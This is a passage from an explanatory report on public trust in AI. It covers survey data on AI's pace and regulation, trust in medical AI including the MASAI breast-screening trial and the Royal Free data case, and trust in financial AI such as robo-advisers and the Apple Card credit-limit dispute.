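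In autumn 2026 a series of safety incidents put the loss of human control over AI in the news. The polls taken closest to the incidents can't show whether they changed public opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

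In February, 63% told Gottfried and colleagues that AI was advancing too quickly, about the same share as in September. But 16% of the February respondents were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the September results gave a view. Among those with a view, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September, which would be a fall. Neither comparison suggests a sharp rise in alarm, but the pollsters and answer options differed, so the evidence is too weak to rule one out. A person might also think AI is developing too fast precisely because it works so well.

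A proper test would require the same pollster to ask the same question before and after the incidents, and no such poll seems to have appeared yet. The National AI Opinion Monitor could provide one, since it has surveyed Americans about their trust in AI three times since October 2024. Fieldwork for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* ended on August 1, 2026, so another round could provide the later measurement. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of everything else people heard about AI that autumn.

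### The companies and their leaders

Trust in AI companies is also low. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans answered "a little" or "not at all" when asked how far they trusted AI developers to act in users' interests. A month earlier, 63% gave one of those two answers when Morning Consult asked about AI itself. The companies seem to be less trusted than the technology, but a 6-point gap between two different polls is weak evidence. In Pew's February survey, 59% lacked confidence in companies, according to The Next Web (2026).

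People may trust technology executives less than they trust AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which distrust extended to the executives who promote AI. Trust in executives is separate from trust in their products, since someone can dislike a company's chief executive and still trust its chatbot to plan a holiday.

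Poll results may also depend on whether the question names specific companies. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trust when it comes to AI, only three answers had more trust than distrust: themselves (by 16 points), their family (7) and their friends (5). More people distrusted than trusted AI companies, and the same was true of news organisations. Yet Morning Consult's ratings of individual AI brands were positive on average. Perhaps "AI companies" makes people think of an industry that threatens jobs, while a brand name makes them think of an app, or of very little.

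Gillespie and colleagues found that people had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in governments. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries in 2025, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe.

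Stanford HAI reports that the United States had the lowest trust in its own government on that question, at 31%, compared with 81% in Singapore. Some of this distrust is about politics rather than AI. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, according to Good Morning America. Between those two polls, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

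### AI in government services

Governments use AI as well as regulate it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, uses a 2025 survey about government agencies that use AI. People rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that these agencies would achieve six outcomes, and a rating of 6 or higher counted as confident.

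| Expected outcome of government AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The order resembles the split in the Melbourne survey, where people found it easier to believe that AI would work than that it would treat them ethically.

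The OECD calls the 35% of people who were confident of none of the six outcomes "very skeptical". That label is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question. On each question, about a quarter of people gave one of those two answers. Many may have no idea what their government does with AI. About three in ten of those who said they understood AI well enough to explain it were confident of at least five outcomes, compared with one in ten of those who didn't know the term.

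People who trusted their government also tended to expect more from its use of AI, but the OECD did not find that countries with higher trust were more optimistic about it. Both findings can be true, because the first compares people within a country and the second compares national averages. For example, some people may rate both their government and its AI highly because they are generally optimistic or tend to pick high numbers. That would link the two answers within every country, even if countries with higher average trust were no more optimistic about AI.

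A country's general trust in AI is a poor guide to how much its people trust a particular use, as Norway shows. It was among the most trusting advanced economies in the Melbourne survey, with over half of people willing to trust AI, but in the OECD survey it was among the countries where more than 40% had low confidence in the government's use of it.

### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

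The widest differences in the Melbourne survey are between countries. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. It averaged 57% in the 17 countries the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies and 39% in the advanced ones. National wealth alone doesn't explain the gap, since the emerging group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where over 60% were willing to trust AI, and Poland, where 41% were.

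Training is one possible explanation for the gap in trust. Half of the people surveyed in emerging economies had some training or education in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies. This 18-point gap is the same size as the gap in trust, but training could account for the whole difference in trust only if every trained person trusted AI and no untrained person did. If trained people were 30 points more likely to trust AI, which is a generous assumption, training would account for only about 5 of the 18 points. Even that may overstate its effect, since some people presumably took a course because they already liked AI.

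Experience of AI's benefits is also limited as an explanation. In emerging economies 82% had experienced or observed benefits, against 65% elsewhere. If that experience made people 40 points more likely to trust AI, it would account for about 7 points of the difference in trust, some of which would overlap with the effect of training. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how large the benefits were. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may do more good where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. A patient who would otherwise wait two weeks for a radiologist has less to gain from a program than one who would never see a radiologist.

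Confidence in institutions probably matters too. People in emerging economies had more confidence in technology companies and were more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. As a group, these attitudes had the strongest link with trust in the team's statistical model. The OECD's result is a reason for caution, because a link between individuals doesn't necessarily explain a difference between countries. However, the OECD asked only about government AI, and mostly in richer countries.

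The samples are a more serious problem. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for age and education. Those controls address the excess of graduates in the sample, but they can't show what people who never go online think.

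There are signs that leaving these people out inflates the trust figures for emerging economies. In the Melbourne survey, 72% of employees in emerging economies regularly used AI at work, against 49% in advanced economies. Stanford HAI contrasts this with data on whole populations, in which AI use is higher in richer countries. Respondents in emerging economies were therefore probably unusually keen users, and keen users tend to trust AI more. If online panels missed 40% of adults in these countries, and only 30% of the missing adults trusted AI, the share of all adults who trust AI would be 46% rather than 57%, and the gap with advanced economies would shrink from 18 points to 7.

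People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The questions on emotions offer a rough test because they covered good and bad feelings in the same format, so a general habit of choosing high answers would raise both. In emerging economies, more people were optimistic (82% against 61%) but fewer were worried (56% against 64%), so this habit can't be the only explanation. A habit of giving polite or positive answers could still produce this pattern.

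Much of the gap is probably real among the kind of people who answer online surveys. The size of the gap among everyone else is unknown, and the published figures are more likely to overstate it than understate it. Enthusiasm in these countries can also change. In India, the Ipsos measure of nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

### More use with less trust

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% while trust fell. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found a rise in chatbot use similar to the one Laughlin reported.

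Many people evidently use AI without trusting it. In the 47-country survey, 66% of respondents used AI at least every few months, but only 44% of those asked about generative AI were willing to trust it. Even if everyone who trusted it also used AI, about 22% used AI but were not willing to trust generative AI.

Many people may think that AI is useful to them but bad for everyone else. In the Pew survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it, but the same people rated AI's effect on society far less favorably. The youngest adults show this combination most clearly. Americans under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

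Employers account for some of the rise. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI grew from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024, and half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it.

Less trust has not necessarily made people more careful. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Someone who tells a pollster she is wary of AI may still paste its answer into a report without reading it when a deadline is close.

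## What does trust in medical AI depend on?

Patients who trust their health system are much more likely to trust it to use AI, but trust in doctors doesn't make people choose a machine over a doctor. In most experiments, people prefer the human when they have no reason to think the machine is better, and many switch when they learn the machine is more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested whether a real record of good results has the same effect.

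### Trust in the health system

Gillespie and colleagues suggested that people trust AI more in healthcare than elsewhere partly because they trust doctors. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested a version of this idea on a random sample of 2,039 American adults. In the summer of 2023, they asked people how true it was that their health care system would use AI responsibly, and that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. People answered on a four-point scale from "not true" to "very true", with the top two answers counted as trust and the bottom two as low trust. 65.8% had low trust in the system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to prevent harm.

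These people didn't necessarily object to AI itself, since their trust in the health care system in general averaged only 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 12. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which a third of Americans had confidence in the system, about the same as the share who trusted it to use AI responsibly.

After allowing for age, education, income and other differences, Nong and Platt found that people with high general trust had 4.29 times the odds of trusting the health system to use AI responsibly, compared with people with low general trust. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so the share who trusted the system was less than 4.29 times as high. For example, if 20 in every 100 people with low general trust trusted the system with AI, about 52 in 100 people with high general trust would.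 People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had odds about a third lower than everyone else.

Nong and Platt found no clear link between knowledge of AI and trust, but they measured knowledge with one true-or-false question, about whether AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. People who answered correctly had 1.25 times the odds of trusting the system, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.7, so knowledge may well have a moderate effect. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 13,000 patients in several countries, found a stronger link. Among the 211 patients who called themselves experts on AI, 77% were confident that it would improve health care, compared with 49% of all patients. But enthusiasts are probably more likely to call themselves experts.

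Trust in the health system and trust in its use of AI are linked partly because the questions overlap. Someone who thinks her hospital does most things badly is unlikely to say it would use AI well. People seem to judge a hospital's AI as one more thing the hospital does, which is different from trusting a program because a doctor uses it.

### Choosing between a doctor and a machine

In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 Americans to imagine that their family doctor suspected they had either leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. Respondents chose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where a nurse would draw blood and an AI system would do all the analysis, at the same cost. After the results were weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose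 the specialist and 47.1% chose the AI.

Trust in AI companies made people more likely to choose the AI clinic, but trust in their own doctor or hospital did not. Each extra point of trust in AI companies on an 11-point scale multiplied the odds by 1.29, so two people five points apart would differ in their odds by a factor of about 3.6. The finding on doctors and hospitals seems to contradict Nong and Platt, but in this experiment the alternative to the AI was another doctor, Dr. Williams. A patient who trusts doctors has as much reason to see Dr. Williams as to accept her own doctor's offer of an AI clinic.

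Robertson and colleagues also varied the details at random. When the family doctor said scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.48, roughly the difference between 45% and 55% of people. The odds rose by a factor of 1.25 when the doctor said she had been recommending the AI clinic to all her patients and that it had appointments available. Some people may have responded to the convenience, but nearly all of the 24 patients the team had interviewed earlier in Arizona said they would rely heavily on their doctor in deciding whether to use AI.

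People may trust doctors less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI, 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis, and 3.66 when the doctor used it only for administration. People were also less willing to make an appointment if the doctor used AI. The drops are small, but they count against the idea that people simply extend their trust in doctors to medical AI.

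### The fear of being treated as average

Some people prefer a doctor to medical AI because they believe a machine will miss what is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry uniqueness neglect. They found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants considered care for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The result about other people's care is the strongest evidence for uniqueness neglect, because people who just thought machines were inaccurate would have worried about other patients too.

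*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), a patient survey, also suggests that trust depends on more than accuracy. Among respondents, 36% thought AI would make fewer mistakes than doctors and 29% thought it would make more, but 93% said it was important to be treated as a person.

Longoni and colleagues' results started a dispute about how strong the resistance is. In three of their studies, participants rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When a human and an AI were equally accurate, people leaned towards the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that when the AI was more accurate, average ratings ran from 4.64 to 5.97, favouring the AI. Longoni and colleagues had instead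 emphasised that people preferred a better human to a worse one even more strongly than they preferred a better AI to a worse human.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. Both sides therefore accept that people are initially reluctant to rely on a machine, and that better performance can overcome this reluctance.

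Another of the original studies gives an idea of the handicap's size. Participants chose among providers that differed in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%), price ($20 to $60) and whether they were human. Whether a provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did, and both mattered far more than price. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, though, and would probably have mattered more over a wider range. Participants' preferences also differed a lot. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants favoured the machine when accuracy and price were equal.

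It's less clear what would make the worry go away. Robertson and colleagues told some people that the AI would use 36 measurements to produce a treatment plan "just for you", and this had no clear effect. A promise that a trained counsellor would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient multiplied the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 1.27. Perhaps people care more about having someone listen to them than about how much data the software uses, but the two effects are too close to be sure they differ.

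### The same advice under different labels

Experiments that compare a doctor with a machine can't easily separate people's dislike of machines from their beliefs about how well machines perform. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) kept the advice identical and changed only its stated source. Participants read four questions that a patient might type into a health website, with answers, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A third of participants believed a doctor had written the answers, a third believed an AI had, and a third believed an AI and a doctor had produced them together.

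In the first study, with 1,050 people, those who saw the doctor's label rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic than either of the other groups did, by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. This means a random person from the doctor group has about a 58% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person from the AI group, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. All three groups found the advice equally easy to understand. A second study of 1,230 people in Britain confirmed these results and found that people were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

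In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the participants who saw the joint label knew the truth. They rated the advice about as low as those who thought a machine had written it alone. This is hard to reconcile with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance vanished when AI supported a doctor's decision. The wording may explain the difference, because Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised, whereas in the earlier study the doctor made the decision. Patients may care more about who decides than about whether a doctor was involved.

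At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those told the answers came from a doctor, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for the two together, with no statistically clear difference. Saving a link involves no commitment, and some people may only have been curious. But this was the only measure of what participants did rather than what they said, and it showed no bias against AI.

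The bias also fades when people judge two unlabelled texts on quality. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) showed 275 Australians part of an invented consultation about an elderly woman with dementia, along with two short summaries of it, one written by a practising family doctor and the other by GPT-4. Most participants (70.9%) would rather receive the AI's summary, and 61.8% found it more empathetic. Only 53.8% correctly guessed which one the AI had written, barely better than chance. Some participants noticed small differences in wording, such as the doctor writing that the woman "suffers from" dementia where the AI had written "has". The doctor had also misspelled the name of the patient's granddaughter.

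One pair of short texts can't establish that AI writes better summaries than doctors, but the result contrasts with the same people's survey answers. Only 16.4% reported high trust in healthcare AI, 42.2% said that suspecting a summary came from AI would lower their trust in it, and 88% would be more comfortable if their doctor checked it first. Their caution was reasonable, because a summary can be warm and clear and still leave out something important, as 76% of them thought AI tools might do.

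### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

When people ask a chatbot a health question, no clinician is responsible for the answer. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants found advice more credible when it appeared to come from a licensed nurse than from AI. But the source mattered less than whether the advice was intuitive, especially when the risk was high. People apparently judge a chatbot's advice much as they judge a nurse's, by whether it fits what they already expect.

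That is a reasonable defence against absurd advice but a poor one against plausible mistakes. A man with mild chest pain who assumes he has indigestion may readily believe a chatbot that suggests an antacid and doubt one that tells him to go to hospital, although the second answer could save his life.

People without medical experience also have trouble checking an AI's reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. An experienced doctor can test an AI's explanation against what she knows, but someone who knows less may treat the explanation itself as evidence that the advice is right. Most patients know less about medicine than medical students do, so they are probably more likely to defer to wrong advice.

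In a 2026 survey of 1,043 Americans, 88% of those who used AI for health or wellness trusted AI in healthcare, compared with 38% of non-users. The users made up 14% of respondents and mostly used AI to get answers to health questions, translate medical language or decide whether symptoms needed attention. HealthTekPak's *AI use in healthcare faces trust divide* reports the survey, which was conducted by two market research firms.

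The firms credit hands-on experience, but people who already trusted AI were presumably more likely to try it, and one survey can't separate the two explanations. Even if use raises trust, that trust may not match how accurate the AI is, because someone whose cough clears up after a week seldom finds out whether the chatbot was right about it.

### A record in breast screening

Randomised trials are a good way to find out whether a medical AI system deserves trust. They compare patients whose care involves AI with similar patients whose care doesn't, and the second group serves as the human benchmark. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is one of the strongest examples. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000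 women.

For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) without AI, which is standard practice. For the other half, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them. The new results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round of screening. The radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the screening.

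| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity is explained by the detection rates, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites from an earlier analysis of the trial. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared later, so screening found 6.4 of 7.95, or 80.5%. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

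The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore passed narrowly, and the trial can't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret, because finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman also raises it. The cancer prevention panel thinks most of the gain is real, since the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), but none of these figures measures deaths.

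This record comes from one way of using AI in one country's screening programme, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. It provides little evidence about AI working alone. More evidence is coming from a study of nearly 700,000 women in England over the next three years, reported in CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Do good results change patients' trust?

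The MASAI trial is strong evidence that this use of AI deserves trust, but no published study seems to have measured women's trust before and after they heard the results. Women in the trial could hardly have learned from experience whether to trust the AI because, as Lund University notes, the examination is the same and the AI is used only afterwards, when someone reads the images.

*Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* cites research from Sweden, England and Australia in which women said they would trust AI only if it had been thoroughly tested. In the studies that *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use in the BreastScreen Programme* reviews, Swedish women strongly supported even AI that makes decisions by itself, while women in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy were less supportive. Swedish support may predate the MASAI trial, so the trial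 may not explain it.

Choice experiments come closer to an answer because they make people trade one thing for another. University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an experiment in which 3,000 American adults chose between imaginary medical visits. Describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised the probability of choosing a visit by up to 32.5%, the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%, and approval by the US regulator also raised it. The study itself, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, was about diagnosing a rash and assumed that patients would know how well the AI performed. People in an experiment can take the stated accuracy as fact, but real patients hear it from a hospital or company that wants them to use the product, if they hear it at all.

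A similar experiment with 802 Australians eligible for breast screening suggests that accuracy has limits as a source of trust (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). People preferred two specialists with access to AI results over one specialist and one AI. To make up for losing the second specialist, the share of radiologists the AI outperformed would have had to rise by about 14 percentage points, for example from 75% to 89%.

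People disliked it even more when AI decided which mammograms no specialist needed to see. Making the AI better than all radiologists, rather than better than 75% of them, would not quite have offset that dislike. MASAI gave the AI less control, since a radiologist read every image.

These averages combine three groups with very different views. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the participants, and this group might well respond to results like MASAI's. Another 42% strongly opposed AI, and the remaining 18% were concerned about it.

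Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against women's wishes could reduce participation in screening by up to 22%. On MASAI's figures, a 22% drop would cancel the gain in cancers detected. Screening 1,000 women without AI finds 5.0 cancers, and screening 780 with AI would also find 5.0, assuming the 220 who stayed away had the same risk as the rest. However, the 22% comes from hypothetical choices, and Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of actual trials. A screening programme could test whether knowing MASAI's results affects attendance by sending them to a random half of the women it invites and comparing turnout between the halves.

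### The Royal Free's patient records

People can distrust medical AI for reasons that clinical results don't address. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public hospital organisation, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable data on 1.6 million patients. The stated purpose was an app to alert staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

*Artificial intelligence for good health* (2021), a review of the ethics literature, reports that critics questioned whether testing the app required so much data and why DeepMind needed to keep it indefinitely. They also said the two organisations had made the arrangement without adequate patient consent, proper consultation with regulators or research approval.

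All of these objections would still stand if the app had caught every case of kidney injury and never given a wrong alert. For example, a woman who had gone to the hospital years earlier with a broken wrist would have had no new reason to doubt its ability, but she would have had reason to doubt its integrity because, like Baier's babysitter, it had gone beyond what she had entrusted to it.

The Royal Free's data was identifiable and went to a company owned by Google. The review describes this arrangement as a threat to public trust, but it doesn't report how many patients trusted the hospital less afterwards. Pearce and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what might have bothered patients. Using non-identifiable data to improve the screening service or the AI made no detectable difference to participants' choices. Participants were put off more by an international company owning the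 AI and profiting from it than by the AI deciding which mammograms no specialist would see.

A hospital that loses trust over data may also find patients warier of its next AI tool, even one from a different company, because general trust in the health system had the strongest link with trust in its use of AI in Nong and Platt's survey. In this case, the hospital could have answered most of its critics by asking patients first, sharing fewer records and setting a date for DeepMind to delete them, but not by making the kidney alert more accurate.

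## When do people trust AI with their money?

Customers can use some financial AI without trusting it much if somebody else pays for its mistakes, as when a bank refunds stolen money. A hospital can't undo a missed tumour in the same way. When their own money is at risk, people in some experiments care more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm earns them. They are warier when they could lose money or when the AI can act without their approval.

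### Who pays for a mistake

Banks, lenders and investment firms use AI for tasks that expose customers to very different risks, so an answer about trust in "AI in banking" isn't very informative.

| Use | Who loses if the AI is wrong | Can the customer see the error? | Can she avoid the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Often the bank, if it must refund missed fraud; the customer, if it blocks a genuine payment | Usually, and quickly | Only by changing banks, and the next one probably has a similar system |
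| Customer service | The customer, unless she complains successfully | Not if the wrong answer sounds right | Yes, if she can reach a person |
| Investment advice | The customer | Seldom, because good advice can lose money and bad advice can make it | Yes, fairly easily |
| Credit decisions | The lender, if a borrower doesn't repay; the applicant, if she would have repaid but is refused | Seldom, because a refused applicant can't prove she would have repaid | Partly, though other lenders may use the same credit records |

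Fraud detection requires the least trust from customers. A wrongly declined card is annoying, but customers notice it and can often fix it with a phone call. Even so, people may think of AI more as a cause of fraud than as a defence against it. In April 2026 the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 bank customers for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) reports that 62% were highly concerned that more AI in financial services would increase the risk of fraud or scams. The question didn't distinguish criminals' use of AI from banks' use of it against them.

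On customer service, 59% in the same survey were highly concerned that AI would leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a fee may not find out until the bank charges her, and then she needs someone with the power to correct it.

### A human or an algorithm

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that people expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. They tested this with four Facebook advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on the dating advertisement when the advice came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice. In another test, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew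 more clicks when it claimed that measurable data were the best way to choose a partner, so the aversion seems to depend partly on how people think about the task.

The two field studies by Castelo and colleagues recorded whether people clicked on advertisements instead of asking about their attitudes, and had more than 56,000 participants. The result is evidence that people don't avoid financial advice from an algorithm, but since clicking on an advertisement risks nothing, it doesn't show that they would trust one with their savings.

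In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults acting as investors could tie their pay to the results of a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference for the human or the algorithm. Older savers with more money at stake might choose differently, and returns are a less helpful guide in real markets, where a good year may be luck.

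Fear of betrayal may give people a reason to prefer an algorithm to a human adviser. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, an experiment on following financial experts, found that this fear made people much less willing to rely on a human expert but had no such effect with an algorithm. It estimates that refusing the human's advice cost participants 20% of their later earnings. If Baier was right that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, people may rely on an algorithm more readily because they don't have to trust it.

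Outside the laboratory, though, a company chooses what the algorithm recommends, and customers who know which company owns the software can feel betrayed by that company. In the FCA's survey, 63% of respondents were highly concerned that AI would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than them.

### Robo-advisers and the risk of loss

A robo-adviser is an automated service that chooses investments for its clients and often manages them too. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022), participants could either spread money across investments themselves or hand the task to a robo-adviser, which always made the choice with the highest expected payment. Many instead divided the money equally and earned less as a result. Participants who had to decide for other people tried harder and did better, but even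 they consulted the robo-adviser in only about 40% of cases.

The experiments offered different alternatives, which may be why this result seems to conflict with Germann and Merkle's. Their investors chose between a human manager and an algorithm, so they gave up control either way. Participants in the robo-adviser experiment could keep control, and some who turned down the algorithm might also have turned down a human adviser. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. A reluctance to delegate would explain both results without any special dislike of machines.

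In *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, Bizer and Filiz (2024) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert when the decision could lose them money. This reluctance costs them money, because a better adviser is at least as useful when there is something to lose. The finding also suggests that a robo-adviser that attracts clients in a rising market could lose some when prices fall.

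These experiments can't settle whether real clients would leave, because losing a small payment in an afternoon is not much like watching a pension shrink for a year. A fair test would compare withdrawals by robo-adviser clients with withdrawals by human advisers' clients after similar losses. Comparing robo-adviser clients before and after a loss wouldn't be enough, because people also leave human advisers after a bad year.

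In Britain, interest in using AI to manage money varies with age and income. In the FCA's survey, 49% of people aged 18 to 24 said they would definitely or probably use an AI tool that reviewed their finances and made recommendations, compared with 17% of those aged 75 and over. The share was 25% in households earning less than £15,000 and 48% in those earning £100,000 or more. But it was also 46% among people the survey classed as financially vulnerable, who can least afford a mistake.

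### The Apple Card dispute

People applying for credit normally see only their own results, but the dispute over the Apple Card began because married couples could compare theirs. Apple launched the card in August 2019, and the bank Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and how much they could borrow. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share property. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes him as adding that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction".

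Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits within days, which may have looked to some people like an admission. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). It looked for deliberate use of an applicant's sex and for rules that seemed neutral but led to worse outcomes for women. Its analysts examined nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The bank could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

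The bank assessed each person separately, but many of those who complained believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same credit terms. Suppose a couple own a house together and pay the mortgage from a joint account, but only the husband's name is on the loan. Each payment adds only to his record of repaying debt. A lender could then offer him a much higher credit limit than his wife without knowing the sex of either.

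An analysis that compares women with men who have equally short credit records would not detect the disadvantage women face when their records are shorter than men's. Whether that disadvantage is unfair depends on why the records differ. The New York State Department of Financial Services wrote that its findings didn't disprove wider inequality in access to credit. It called for improvements to credit scoring and to the laws against discrimination in lending.

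The regulator did criticise how Goldman Sachs had treated customers. The law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit. Customers unhappy with their limit had to wait six months to appeal, and the bank seemed unprepared for its decisions to surprise people. It dropped the wait in November 2019. The companies later published an explanation of how the bank made decisions, and started a programme to help refused applicants qualify. By the time the regulator reported, more than 70,000 people had joined the programme and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card.

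The case is good evidence that customers can see a lawful decision as discrimination when nobody will explain it, but much weaker evidence of how much trust the public lost. The regulator interviewed people who had complained, and most complainants had previously had little trouble getting credit. In the FCA's 2026 survey, 42% were highly concerned that AI in finance would treat people unfairly because of their background, the lowest figure for any of the 12 risks listed. Perhaps most respondents didn't expect to be treated unfairly themselves, or assumed they would never find out if they were.

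### Explaining a refusal

Better explanations might have calmed the Apple Card customers. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations also help people to spot bad decisions, in an experiment for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined that they were applying for credit. For each of five applications, they saw the applicant's details and an algorithm's decision, then chose whether to accept or challenge it. They earned money for correct answers.

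The algorithm had handled two of the applications correctly. It had wrongly refused the other three, each for a different reason:

- It used false data, showing a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had.
- It relied entirely on debt-collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
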